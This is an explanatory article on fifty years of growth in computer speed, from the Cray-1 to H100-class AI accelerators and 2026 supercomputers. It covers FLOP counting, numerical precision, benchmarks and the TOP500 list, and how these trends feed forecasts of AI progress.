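# Growth in computing hardware from the Cray-1 to modern AI accelerators, and its use in forecasting AI progress

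## The quantities a hardware-based forecast uses

Forecasters who use computing hardware to predict progress in artificial intelligence (AI) extend past trends in the speed and price of computers, then infer what AI systems will be able to do. Since the Cray-1 supercomputer appeared in 1976, the fastest computers have become more than ten billion times faster, and the price of a calculation has fallen by a factor of hundreds of millions or more. Hardware is attractive to forecasters largely because few other things relevant to AI have been measured for so long.

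Nearly all current AI systems are built on neural networks, which are programs containing millions or billions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers set the parameters through training, in which a computer processes many examples and repeatedly adjusts the parameters to reduce the network's errors. Inference means running the finished network to get answers. Both training and inference consist almost entirely of additions and multiplications, and networks trained with more of these operations have tended to perform better.

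The two remaining questions are how fast hardware has improved and how far that improvement explains past progress in AI or predicts future progress. A forecaster can answer the first correctly and still get the second badly wrong.

### Operations, and operations per second

Computers store most fractional and very large numbers as floating-point numbers, which have a string of digits and an exponent, much like scientific notation (e.g. 6.02 × 10²³) but in base two. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single arithmetic operation on these numbers, such as an addition or multiplication.

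Sources differ on what counts as a floating-point operation. TOP500, the project that has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers since 1993, counts only additions and multiplications, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. *Article 3* of the European Union's AI Act, as published by the European Commission, defines the term more loosely as "any mathematical operation or assignment involving floating-point numbers". Chips often do a multiplication and an addition in a single step, which some papers count as one operation. *Estimation*, the guide to the figures in the research group Epoch AI's widely used database of AI models, counts that step as two. Mixing these two conventions puts a factor-of-two error into a forecast's inputs.

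FLOP is an amount of calculation, and FLOP per second, or FLOP/s, is a speed, just as miles are a distance and miles per hour a speed. Nvidia's H100, a chip that many developers have used to train AI, can reach about 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, so it could perform at most 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in a day. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities" once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ FLOP. A single H100 would need about 317 years to perform that much calculation at that speed, so developers run thousands of them at once. Writers use "FLOPS" for both the amount and the speed, and usually only the context shows which one they mean.

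Older sources, including some early AI forecasts, give computing speed in MIPS, or millions of instructions per second. Many computers had no floating-point circuits before the late 1980s, and MIPS could describe the speed of any machine. But a single instruction can be a simple bookkeeping step on one design and a long series of arithmetic operations on another. MIPS is therefore a poor way to compare very different machines, and no fixed rate converts it into FLOP/s.

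### Precision

Precision is the number of bits a computer uses to store each number. Scientific computing normally uses 64. Neural networks tolerate much lower precision, so AI developers use 16 bits, 8 or even 4. Epoch AI notes in its data on machine-learning hardware that formats with more bits are more exact but need more storage and computation.

A chip's speed depends on the numerical precision it uses. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, gives the H100's speed as 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and states that 8-bit formats typically run about twice as fast. A developer who switches from 16 to 8 bits can therefore roughly double the FLOP/s of existing chips.

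The usual ways of counting operations hide differences in precision. In its guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) tells developers to count all operations equally, whatever their precision, and Epoch AI does the same in its database. TOP500, by contrast, accepts only results computed at 64 bits or more. Both rules are sensible for their purposes, but dividing an AI chip's 8-bit speed by an old supercomputer's 64-bit speed combines the gain from better hardware with the gain from lower-precision arithmetic.

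Most of the low-precision work happens on accelerators, chips that do many calculations in parallel. The main kinds are graphics processing units (GPUs), originally designed to draw images, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs). The H100, a GPU, is so common that analysts now state data center capacity in H100-equivalents.

### Peak and sustained speed

The speed on a chip's data sheet is its peak, the rate it would reach if every arithmetic unit were always busy. It can be calculated without running a program. TOP500 gives the example of Intel's Itanium 2 processor, which runs at 1.5 billion clock cycles a second and can complete four operations per cycle, for a peak of 6 billion FLOP/s. No program will exceed the peak, which the same page compares to a "speed of light" for the machine.

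Sustained speed is the speed a real program reaches. TOP500 measures it with Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations. *The Linpack Benchmark* lists the measured figure, Rmax, beside the theoretical peak, Rpeak. The gap between them depends heavily on the program. China's Sunway TaihuLight, the fastest computer of 2016, reached 93 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s on Linpack out of a peak of 125 × 10¹⁵, or 74 percent. Training a language model usually reaches a smaller share of peak. Erben and colleagues give a usual range of 20 to 60 percent, and Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 percent for large runs spread over many chips. Speed falls below peak because the arithmetic units sit idle until data arrives from memory or over the network, and because some steps cannot start until others have finished.

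Utilization is the share of a machine's peak speed that a program achieves. Comparing one machine's sustained speed with another's peak speed can easily produce an error of a factor of two to five.

### Rates of growth

Quantities that grow by a steady percentage need only a little mathematics. If something grows by some ratio over some number of years, then

growth rate g = ln(ratio) / years
doubling time = ln 2 / g = 0.693 / g
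tenfold time = ln 10 / g = 3.32 doubling times

where ln is the natural logarithm. Suppose chips become 16 times faster in eight years. Then g = 2.77 / 8 = 0.347, the doubling time is two years, and the tenfold time is 6.6 years. The growth from one year to the next is e^g, or 1.41×. That is an increase of 41 percent a year and not 34.7 percent, because g describes continuous compounding. The two numbers are easy to confuse.

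Sources state the same trend in different ways, and the formulas convert between them. The November 5, 2026 update of Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* gives the yearly growth of four relevant quantities. The tenfold times and the doubling time for training cost are calculated with the formulas.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Tenfold time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing used to train leading language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 1.4 years |
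| Cost of training them | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 1.8 years |
| Total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter | 2.5× | 9 months | 2.5 years |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 1.7 years | 5.8 years |

The formulas can also express errors as time, which is often more useful. A factor-of-two error in counting operations is equivalent to 1.7 years of progress in chip performance per dollar, or five months on the much steeper trend in training.

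### From dollars to ability

Almost every forecast of this kind follows one chain of multiplications, though many start partway along it or skip a step:

dollars × price-performance = computing speed
computing speed × running time × utilization = training compute
training compute × algorithmic efficiency = effective compute
effective compute → ability, by some further rule

Price-performance is the computing speed that a dollar buys, measured in FLOP/s per dollar. Suppose a developer spends $30 million on accelerators that cost $30,000 each and peak at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. The developer gets 1,000 chips with a combined peak of 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. The chip price is a round number for illustration, and the calculation ignores electricity, buildings and staff.

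Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. If those chips run for 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds, at 40 percent utilization, they perform 3.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Commission's guidelines use the same calculation, C = N · L · H · U, where N is the number of chips, L is the length of the run in seconds, H is the peak speed of each chip and U is the utilization.

Training compute can also be estimated from the number of parameters and the amount of training text, which provides a good check on the first method. A language model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or two FLOP, for each token (a word or piece of a word) in the training text. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more, for a total of about six FLOP per parameter per token. Erben and colleagues use this method to estimate 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, a model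 with 405 billion parameters that Meta trained on 16,384 H100s. At 40 percent utilization, those chips would need 67 days, which fits the two to four months that the study gives as usual for a large run. When Erben and colleagues applied both methods to 23 models, the results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average.

Such agreement is possible only when the developer publishes the details, and many do not. Epoch AI therefore grades its estimates by how certain they are. It expects its "confident" estimates to be within a factor of 3 of the true value, and its "speculative" ones, including its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4, to be within a factor of 31. At a growth rate of 5× a year, growth by a factor of 31 takes about two years.

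Algorithmic efficiency improves as researchers find methods that reach the same result with less calculation. *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates the gain at about 3× a year. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the total gain since a base year. If the 90-day run used methods three times as efficient as those of the base year, its effective compute is 9.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the amount the older methods would have needed to produce an equally good model.

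*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) relates investment to AI performance with two nested functions, p = f_a(f_h(i)). Hardware price-performance determines the compute budget f_h(i) that an investment i buys, and algorithmic efficiency determines the performance p that a model reaches with that budget. Performance here means something directly measurable, such as how well a model predicts the next word of a text. The paper distinguishes it from capabilities, the problems a model can solve in the world, which are harder to quantify and may appear abruptly.

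The last step in the forecast, from training compute to what a model can do, is the weakest. According to Erben and colleagues, the compute used in a language model's main phase of training closely tracks its error in predicting text, but it tracks average scores over many tests more loosely and is a poor guide to performance on any single task. Later phases of training make the relationship even less reliable. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on such a phase and got a disproportionately large improvement in reasoning.

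### Where hardware enters

Hardware affects the first link directly, through price-performance, and the second because faster memory and networks raise utilization. People decide how many dollars to spend and how long the run lasts. Better methods are separate from both hardware and these decisions.

Epoch AI broke down the growth in training compute for leading models from 2018 on. Hardware speed grew 1.41× a year, the number of chips in a training run 1.69× and the length of the run 1.53×. On a logarithmic scale, faster chips account for only about a quarter of the growth, and the rest came from using more chips and running them for longer.

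People quote the trend in one quantity as if it were the trend in another, and the error compounds over time. Training compute grows 5× a year, which would multiply it by nearly ten million in ten years. Performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, which would multiply it by 54. Someone who hears that "computing for AI grows fivefold a year" and applies that rate to the performance per dollar of chips would overestimate a decade of growth by a factor of about 180,000.

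Falling prices for AI are similarly easy to misread, because they reflect better algorithms as well as better hardware. Pilz and colleagues cite the cost of training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, which fell from over $1,000 in 2017 to $5 in 2021, a factor of at least 200. Accelerator price-performance was doubling only about every two years, which accounts for a factor of four over that period. Better algorithms were halving the compute needed for this task every nine months, which accounts for a factor of 40. Together they give a factor of 160, not far short of the actual fall, with algorithms contributing much more than hardware.

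Inference capacity can grow faster than computing capacity. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights* of November 2026, the world's capacity to run AI agents, models that carry out long tasks step by step, grew 4.6× in a year, while computing capacity grew 2.6×. A forecaster who counted only chips would have missed about 37 percent of the growth in agent capacity, measured on a logarithmic scale.

Because the links multiply, trends in different links can also be checked against one another. Spending on training grows 3.5× a year and performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year, which together imply that training compute grows 5.2× a year. Epoch AI's direct estimate is 5×. Some of the agreement may be luck, because the periods behind these figures do not match exactly. On a logarithmic scale, about three quarters of the growth comes from higher spending. If spending stopped rising and price-performance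 kept improving at the same rate, the next tenfold increase in training compute would take nearly six years instead of less than a year and a half.

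## Measuring how fast computers have become

Cray Research delivered the first Cray-1 in 1976. People still cite its speed as 160 million, 138 million or 250 million FLOP/s, and none of these figures is a mistake.

The Cray-1's peak speed was 160 million floating-point operations per second. Its clock ticked every 12.5 nanoseconds, or 80 million times a second. Separate circuits handled floating-point addition and multiplication, and each worked as a pipeline. An addition took six ticks, for example, but a new one could start at every tick. With both pipelines full, the machine produced 80 million sums and 80 million products a second.

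Independent testers found that the Cray-1 could sustain 138 million FLOP/s, or 86 percent of its peak. A program could reach this speed only if it used main memory sparingly. To limit memory use, a program could keep numbers in the Cray-1's eight vector registers, small fast stores that held 64 numbers each, and pass results from one pipeline straight into the next. Memory could transfer only one number per tick. A program that fetched two long lists, added them and stored the sums needed three transfers for each addition, so it could never exceed 27 million FLOP/s.

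The testers also recorded short bursts of 250 million FLOP/s, well above the nominal peak of 160 million. The Cray-1 had no division circuit, so programs divided by multiplying by reciprocals, which a third floating-point pipeline approximated. Three pipelines each producing 80 million results a second give 240 million, which probably explains most of the burst figure. The nominal peak counts only additions and multiplications, as TOP500's current rule does.

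The US Energy Research and Development Administration asked for 20 to 60 million FLOP/s in its Class VI computers, which is less than any of these speeds, and in early 1978 the Cray-1 was the only machine that qualified. For a long trend, 138 million FLOP/s is the best starting point because it is a sustained speed, like the modern figures.

### Fifty years at 64 bits

The Cray-1 stored numbers in 64 bits and TOP500 still requires 64-bit results, so computers from the past half century can be compared at the same precision. All speeds in this table are in 64-bit FLOP/s.

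| Year | Machine | Peak | Sustained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Cray-1 | 1.60 × 10⁸ | 1.38 × 10⁸ |
| 1983 | Cray X-MP, 2 processors | 4.2 × 10⁸ | – |
| 1985 | Cray-2, 4 processors | 1.95 × 10⁹ | – |
| 1988 | Cray Y-MP, 8 processors | 2.67 × 10⁹ | 2.14 × 10⁹ |
| 1997 | ASCI Red | 1.45 × 10¹² | 1.07 × 10¹² |
| 2008 | Roadrunner | 1.38 × 10¹⁵ | 1.03 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2022 | Frontier | 1.69 × 10¹⁸ | 1.10 × 10¹⁸ |
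| 2026 | LineShine | 2.74 × 10¹⁸ | 2.20 × 10¹⁸ |

The peak speeds of the 1980s machines are calculated from their clock speeds. Each of the Y-MP's eight processors could finish an addition and a multiplication every 6 nanoseconds, which gives a peak of 8 × 2 / (6 × 10⁻⁹), or 2.67 × 10⁹ FLOP/s. The Y-MP's sustained speed is for a Linpack problem of 1,000 equations. The table gives the Linpack results with which ASCI Red, Roadrunner and Frontier, all at American national laboratories, became the first machines on TOP500's lists to pass 10¹², 10¹⁵ and 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, respectively. Oak Ridge National Laboratory has since raised Frontier's result to 1.353 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Centre in Shenzhen, has 13.8 million processor cores, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2026). TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026) puts its Linpack speed at about 80 percent of its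 peak.

LineShine performs 2.198 × 10¹⁸ floating-point operations per second, 16 billion times the Cray-1's 138 million. Speed therefore doubled 33.9 times in 50 years, or once every 17.7 months on average, which is growth of 1.6× a year.

The choice among the Cray-1's three speeds hardly affects the result. Starting from the 250 million burst gives 18.2 months, and comparing peak with peak gives 17.7 again. A factor-of-two error at either end adds or removes one doubling out of 34 and moves the doubling time by half a month. Over shorter spans the end points matter a great deal more:

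| Period | Machines | Growth in sustained speed | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1976–1988 | Cray-1 to Y-MP | 16× | 3 years |
| 1988–1997 | Y-MP to ASCI Red | 500× | 12 months |
| 1997–2008 | ASCI Red to Roadrunner | 960× | 13 months |
| 2008–2022 | Roadrunner to Frontier | 1,070× | 17 months |
| 2022–2026 | Frontier to LineShine | 2× | 4 years |

In no period in the table did speed double exactly every 18 months. Extending the Cray-1-to-Y-MP trend from 1988 gives a fastest computer in 2026 about 170,000 times slower than LineShine, while extending the Y-MP-to-ASCI Red trend from 1997 gives one about 240 times faster than LineShine.

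### What happens at other precisions

Recent GPUs do not fit into a 64-bit table very well. These are peak speeds for single Nvidia chips, in FLOP/s:

| Year | Chip | 64-bit | 16-bit | 8-bit | 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | H100 | 6.7 × 10¹³ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.0 × 10¹⁵ | – |
| 2024 | B200 | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 2.25 × 10¹⁵ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | 9 × 10¹⁵ |
| 2025 | B300 | 1.3 × 10¹² | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 5 × 10¹⁵ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ |

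All of these speeds are "dense", including the 4-bit figure for the B200 from SemiAnalysis' *AI Chips for LLM Inference*. Nvidia often advertises "sparse" speeds that are up to twice as high, on the assumption that many of the numbers are zeros, which the chip can skip.

Between the H100 and the B300, 8-bit speed rose 2.5-fold and 64-bit speed fell about 50-fold. Nvidia cut back on 64-bit circuits to make room for the low-precision arithmetic its AI customers wanted. At 64 bits, a B300 is slightly slower than ASCI Red was in 1997. A forecaster who tracked only 64-bit speed would conclude that GPUs were getting slower.

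Supercomputers also have a low-precision test, HPL-MxP, a variant of Linpack that does most of its arithmetic at low precision and then corrects the answer to 64-bit accuracy. LineShine reached 7.92 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s on it, according to Jon Peddie Research's *China's LineShine tops the TOP500 and it did it without GPUs*. That is 3.6 times its ordinary Linpack speed but places it only fourth. Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* attributes the small gain largely to LineShine's lack of accelerators. Using the HPL-MxP result as the end point shortens the doubling time since the Cray-1 from 17.7 months to 16.8.

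AI data centers shorten the doubling time further. The two largest that Epoch AI tracks, SpaceX's Colossus 2 and OpenAI's Stargate Abilene, together have the computing power of 2.12 million H100s, according to ITPro's *The AI data center boom is sapping the strength of the Top500*. The larger therefore has the power of at least 1.06 million H100s, or an 8-bit peak of at least 2.1 × 10²¹ FLOP/s. That is nearly 44 doublings from the Cray-1's peak, or one every 13.8 months. About three of those doublings come from using 8-bit numbers instead of 64-bit ones. Without them, the doubling time is 14.8 months, and the rest of the difference from LineShine comes mostly from having so many chips in one place.

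Doubling times of 18 months and 14 months are both defensible estimates of the growth in computer speed since the Cray-1, but over 50 years they imply total speedups that differ by a factor of about 800. A forecast that starts from the 64-bit rate should use 64-bit speeds throughout.

### Linpack

Linpack began in the 1970s as a library of programs for linear algebra. Its 1979 user's guide listed how long various computers took to solve 100 equations in 100 unknowns, and the list grew into a benchmark.

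The program uses the method taught in school for solving two or three equations. It subtracts multiples of one equation from the others to remove an unknown, repeats this until one unknown is left, and works backward to find the rest. For n equations this takes about ⅔n³ + 2n² operations, and the speed is that number divided by the running time. TOP500 does not allow methods that need fewer operations, because the result would then partly reflect the algorithm.

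Teams that run HPL, the version of Linpack that TOP500 uses, choose the number of equations, n, themselves and pick the largest that fits in memory. With 25 million equations, the matrix of coefficients has 6.25 × 10¹⁴ entries and takes up 5 petabytes. Solving the system takes about 10²² operations, or about 17 million for each entry in the matrix, and would take LineShine 79 minutes at its Linpack speed. Linpack gets so close to peak because the processors can do a lot of arithmetic on each block of numbers they fetch before going back to memory for more.

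The Cray-1's memory held about a million numbers, enough for a 1,024 by 1,024 matrix and nothing else. On the 1979 test of 100 equations, it reached about 14 million FLOP/s, a tenth of its best sustained speed, because the problem was small and the program was not tuned to the machine. Starting the trend from that result gives 37 doublings and a doubling time of 16 months. This overstates the growth because, although both endpoints are Linpack results, the first comes from a small fixed problem and the second from a problem sized to fill the later machine's memory.

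### HPCG

Many scientific programs do little arithmetic on each number they fetch from memory, so Linpack is a poor guide to their speed. Jack Dongarra, one of Linpack's creators, later helped design a second benchmark, the High-Performance Conjugate Gradient (HPCG), to represent such programs.

HPCG solves the kind of equations used to simulate heat flow through a solid block. A three-dimensional grid of points represents the block, and each point's equation involves only that point and its 26 nearest neighbors. Nearly all the coefficients in the matrix are therefore zero, and the program stores only the nonzero ones. It starts with a guess at the solution, calculates how far off the guess is, moves it in a direction that reduces the error, and repeats.

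The processor spends most of its time multiplying the matrix by a list of numbers. For each coefficient, it reads 8 bytes for the value and about 4 for its position, then does one multiplication and one addition. It doesn't use that coefficient again until the next pass. An H100 can read 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second. At 12 bytes for every two operations, it could do at most 5.6 × 10¹¹ FLOP/s on such a problem, or 0.8 percent of its 64-bit peak, and adding arithmetic circuits would not raise that limit.

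Actual scores are close to what this calculation suggests. TOP500's *HPCG* (2026) gives LineShine 22.00 petaflops (22 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s), which puts it first but is only 1 percent of its Linpack speed. The other machines can change places:

| Machine | Linpack rank | HPCG rank | HPCG, petaflops | HPCG as share of Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LineShine | 1 | 1 | 22.00 | 1.0% |
| El Capitan | 2 | 2 | 17.41 | 1.0% |
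| Frontier | 3 | 4 | 14.05 | 1.0% |
| Aurora | 4 | 6 | 5.61 | 0.6% |
| Fugaku | 9 | 3 | 16.00 | 3.6% |

Fugaku, a Japanese machine from 2020, has processors with unusually fast memory for their arithmetic speed. Aurora is more than twice as fast as Fugaku on Linpack, but Fugaku is almost three times as fast as Aurora on HPCG.

The gap between the two benchmarks reflects a long-running trend in which arithmetic has sped up more than memory. The Cray-1 could fetch one number from memory for every two operations at peak, while an H100 can fetch one for every 160, at 64 bits. Epoch AI's *Trends in machine learning hardware*, an older study of AI chips, found that arithmetic speed doubled every 2.3 years and memory speed only every 4.1 years.

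Nobody ran HPCG on a Cray-1, but its memory speed limits what it could have scored. Reading a coefficient and its position would have taken two clock cycles for every two operations, allowing at most 80 million FLOP/s. Going from that to LineShine's 22 petaflops takes 28 doublings, or one every 21 months. The Cray-1's actual score would have been lower, making the doubling time somewhat shorter. Even so, computers have probably improved more slowly at this kind of work than the Linpack record implies.

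Both benchmarks are relevant to AI. Training a neural network consists mostly of multiplying large, dense matrices, so it behaves more like Linpack, while running one for a single user is closer to HPCG.

### Why the TOP500 list has lost the frontier

For most of its history, the TOP500 list was a reasonable guide to the most powerful computers in the world. TOP500 (2026) counted 27 new systems in the November 2026 edition, by far the fewest since the list began in 1993, and the top ten were the same as in June. Tom's Hardware reports that the combined Linpack speed of all 500 machines rose 4.4 percent in six months. At that pace it would take eight years to double, whereas the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter doubles in about nine months.

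According to ITPro, TOP500 attributed this to the AI boom, which has made memory and other components hard to get, and to growth moving from scientific supercomputers to "AI factories". It does not attribute it to slower technical progress. Five American cloud companies owned an estimated 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

Most of those companies' machines never appear in the ranking. Entry is voluntary, and a full Linpack run takes a valuable machine away from paying work. Microsoft's Eagle, in seventh place, is the only machine in the top ten that belongs to a cloud company. Secrecy also leaves gaps in the list. LineShine first appeared in June 2026, already in first place, and TOP500 notes that no other big Chinese system was reported. A machine can enter the list well after it started work.

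The 64-bit rule would keep AI machines out of the top places even if their owners took part. A data center with 100,000 B300s would have a peak of 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP/s at 8 bits, but only 1.3 × 10¹⁷ at 64 bits. The 64-bit figure might just put it in the top thirty, since only 27 machines on the list exceed 10¹⁷ on Linpack. Matching LineShine's 64-bit peak would take about 2.1 million B300s.

Until recently, AI machines and the supercomputers on the TOP500 list were similar enough that the difference between them did not matter much. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) measures AI machines by their 16-bit speed and finds, from data on more than 500 of them, that performance grew 2.5× a year between 2019 and 2025. Over the same six years, the fastest machine on the TOP500 list went from 1.49 × 10¹⁷ to 1.74 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, doubling every 20 months. A forecaster who used the list as a proxy for AI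 hardware in 2019 would have underestimated growth through 2025 by a factor of about 20.

The list is still the best record of 64-bit computing, and its national rankings still draw attention. When LineShine took first place, experts told Reuters that the result might show more about China's wish for self-sufficiency than about its position in AI (*China beats US with world's fastest supercomputer*, 2026).

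### H100-equivalents and bit-weighted performance

Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* converts AI chips to H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak dense 8-bit speed by the H100's and multiplying by the number of chips. Google's TPUv7 is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 on this measure, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI chose 8 bits because it believes that AI companies now use 8-bit formats widely for inference and that the major labs use them for training.

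An alternative is to multiply operations per second by the number of bits in each operation. US export controls on chips use a measure of this kind, total processing performance. With speeds in trillions of FLOP/s, the H100 scores about 15,800 at either 16 bits (989 × 16) or 8 bits (1,979 × 8). The B200 scores 36,000 at either 8 or 4 bits. Epoch AI thinks the choice between the two measures usually doesn't matter, because halving the number of bits usually doubles the speed.

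The exceptions are becoming more important. The B300 is three times as fast at 4 bits as at 8, so it scores 60,000 at 4 bits and 40,000 at 8. The H100 scores only about 4,300 at 64 bits. Comparisons between AI chips and scientific machines are affected most. By 64-bit peak, LineShine equals about 41,000 H100s. Weighting by bits, and using each machine's best-known precision (64 bits for LineShine and 16 for the H100), lowers that to about 11,000. Dividing LineShine's HPL-MxP result by the H100's 16-bit peak gives about 8,000, but this understates LineShine because it compares a sustained speed with a peak one.

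For forecasting AI, the range of 8,000 to 11,000 is more useful than 41,000 because neural networks gain little from 64-bit arithmetic. A measure that fully counts 64-bit performance will overstate how useful machines that specialize in it are for AI.

H100-equivalents still measure peak speed, and Epoch AI calls them an imperfect proxy "based on specifications on paper". Actual training speeds are lower. The Russian technology site iXBT reports in *Nvidia разогнала обучение ИИ-моделей до 13 эксафлопс на 12 288 ускорителях* (2026) that Nvidia sustained 13 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s while training a model with 2 trillion parameters on 12,288 GB300s (B300 chips paired with Nvidia's own processors). That is six times LineShine's Linpack speed, though the training run almost certainly used much lower precision. Each chip averaged 1.06 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, which is 42 percent of peak if the run used 16-bit arithmetic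 and 21 percent if it used 8-bit.

Even that speed depends on the training job and the software, neither of which changes a count of H100-equivalents. When Nvidia trained on passages of 8,000 tokens, each chip reached 1.26 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s. With passages of a million tokens, on 512 chips, the speed fell to 0.88 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s per chip. The new software used for these runs sends data between chips while they calculate. In tests on 256 to 1,024 GPUs, it trained models 1.05 to 1.55 times as fast as an earlier Nvidia method.

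### The Inference Performance Index

Peak speed is an even worse guide to how many people or AI agents a chip can serve. For example, a single H100 running a model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 8 bits, needs about 140 billion operations to produce one token. At peak speed, the chip could do these in 0.07 milliseconds. But it must also read all 70 billion bytes of parameters from memory, which takes 21 milliseconds. With one user, the arithmetic units would be idle more than 99 percent of the time.

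Operators get around this by serving many users at once, so that each reading of the parameters produces a token for all of them. But the chip also keeps a cache of intermediate results for everything the model has read for each user, and users with different histories cannot share a cache. Agents make the problem worse, because the cache for one long task can cover hundreds of thousands of tokens. Memory then limits how many agents a chip can run and how quickly they run.

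Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, introduced Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index, which compares chips by their memory and the connections between them as well as by their arithmetic speed. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), from iXBT, describes the standard task the index uses. A model has 262,000 tokens of context already in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, and the index estimates how many such requests a chip can handle at once. On this index, a GB300 is eight times as capable as an H200, a version of the H100 with more and faster memory, although the GB300's peak 8-bit speed is only about 2.5 times as high.

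Epoch AI reported in November 2026 that the index, applied to all the AI chips sold so far, grew 4.6× (90 percent range 4.2× to 5.1×) from the second quarter of 2025 to the second quarter of 2026, while peak 8-bit speed grew 2.6×. At those rates, the index doubles in about five and a half months and peak 8-bit speed in almost nine. By mid-2026, Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which include the B200 and B300, made up half the world's peak computing power but 73 percent of its capacity for running agents.

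That range covers uncertainty about how many chips of each kind were sold, but not the possibility that the index misstates the chips' performance. When Epoch AI checked the index against a real AI model, Kimi K3, the GB300 handled only about half as much work as predicted. If every type of chip fell short by the same proportion, the growth rate would be unaffected, but it would be lower if only the newest ones did. B300s and GB300s account for 47 percent of the estimated capacity, so halving their contribution would cut the growth from 4.6× to about 3.5×. That is still well above 2.6×, so the direction of the finding looks more certain than its size.

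The 4.6× rate also can't be safely extrapolated for many years. Agent capacity per chip rose eightfold from the H200 to the GB300, but Epoch AI's model gives a gain of only about 2.2× from the GB300 to Nvidia's next chip, the VR200. The slowdown has already begun to show in sales. Chips sold in the second quarter of 2026 added 3.3 times as much agent capacity as those sold a year earlier, which is less than the growth of the total stock.

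A direct measurement would avoid some of these problems. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models and hardware, has a benchmark called AA-AgentPerf that replays the work of real coding agents on a system and finds how many agents the system can run at once without falling below set response speeds. The main result is the number of agents per megawatt of power. The benchmark captures the effects of software and other factors that a data sheet leaves out, but it requires access to a working system, and the results will change as models and programs change. It also has almost no history, so forecasters still have to rely on peak speeds and Linpack for trends longer than a few years.

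## Finding where the extra speed came from

Rising clock speeds drove much of the growth in computer performance for decades. Around 2004 they almost stopped rising, but total performance kept growing because chip designers found other sources of speed. A trend line through total performance doesn't show such a change. Forecasters can split the growth by source to consider how much further each source can go, which differs a great deal between them.

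The split starts from a simple identity:

speed = clock rate × operations per cycle per chip × number of chips

The Cray-1 ran at 80 million cycles a second and could finish two operations per cycle, for a peak of 160 million FLOP/s. It counts as one chip here, although Cray Research built it from 1,662 modules with up to 288 simple chips on each. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives the H100's clock rate as 1.83 billion cycles a second and its 16-bit peak as 989 × 10¹² FLOP/s, which is about 540,000 operations per cycle. The largest AI data center today has roughly the capacity of a million H100s.

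| | Cray-1 | One H100 | A million H100s | Total growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clock rate, cycles per second | 8 × 10⁷ | 1.83 × 10⁹ | 1.83 × 10⁹ | 23× |
| Operations per cycle per chip | 2 | 541,000 | 541,000 | 270,000× |
| Chips | 1 | 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000× |
| Peak speed, FLOP/s | 1.6 × 10⁸ | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10²⁰ | 6.2 × 10¹² |

On a logarithmic scale, the faster clock accounts for 11 percent of the growth, and doing more operations at once accounts for the rest. This comparison mixes precisions, however. At 64 bits, an H100 performs only about 35,000 operations per cycle, but the gain from parallel work is still much larger than the clock's factor of 23.

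### Vector processing

The Cray-1 already did some of its work in parallel. Its processor could decode one vector instruction and then add up to 64 pairs of numbers, whereas an ordinary instruction adds only one pair. Adding two lists of 1,000 numbers took 3.7 clock cycles per sum with vector instructions and 41 with ordinary ones.

The vector method took 59 cycles to add a single pair of numbers, because the entire startup time went toward one result. Vectors became worthwhile at somewhere between two and four numbers. Later parallel hardware also helps only when a program has many identical operations that don't depend on one another. Neural networks have billions of such operations, so they benefit from this hardware far more than most software does.

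### Smaller transistors and the end of Dennard scaling

Intel's Gordon Moore observed that the number of transistors that fit on a chip for the same price doubled about every two years, a pattern known as Moore's law (Asterisk, *Moore’s law may be coming to an end*). An H100 has 80 billion transistors, spaced about 100 nanometers apart, on 814 square millimeters of silicon.

Until the mid-2000s, shrinking a transistor also made it faster without making the chip hotter. Engineers call this Dennard scaling, after Robert Dennard of IBM. Each time a transistor switches, it charges or discharges a small capacitance C at a voltage V, so at clock rate f its power is proportional to C × V² × f. Suppose a new manufacturing process cuts every length to 0.7 of its old value. Then C and V also fall to 0.7 of their old values, and f can rise to 1.4 times its old value. Power per transistor falls to 0.7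 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.48, of what it was. Twice as many transistors fit in the same area, so a chip of the same size gives off about as much heat as before, with a 40 percent faster clock.

If V stays fixed, power per transistor is 0.7 × 1 × 1.4, or about 0.98 times what it was, so doubling the number of transistors roughly doubles the heat. Even if the clock doesn't speed up, the heat rises by 40 percent.

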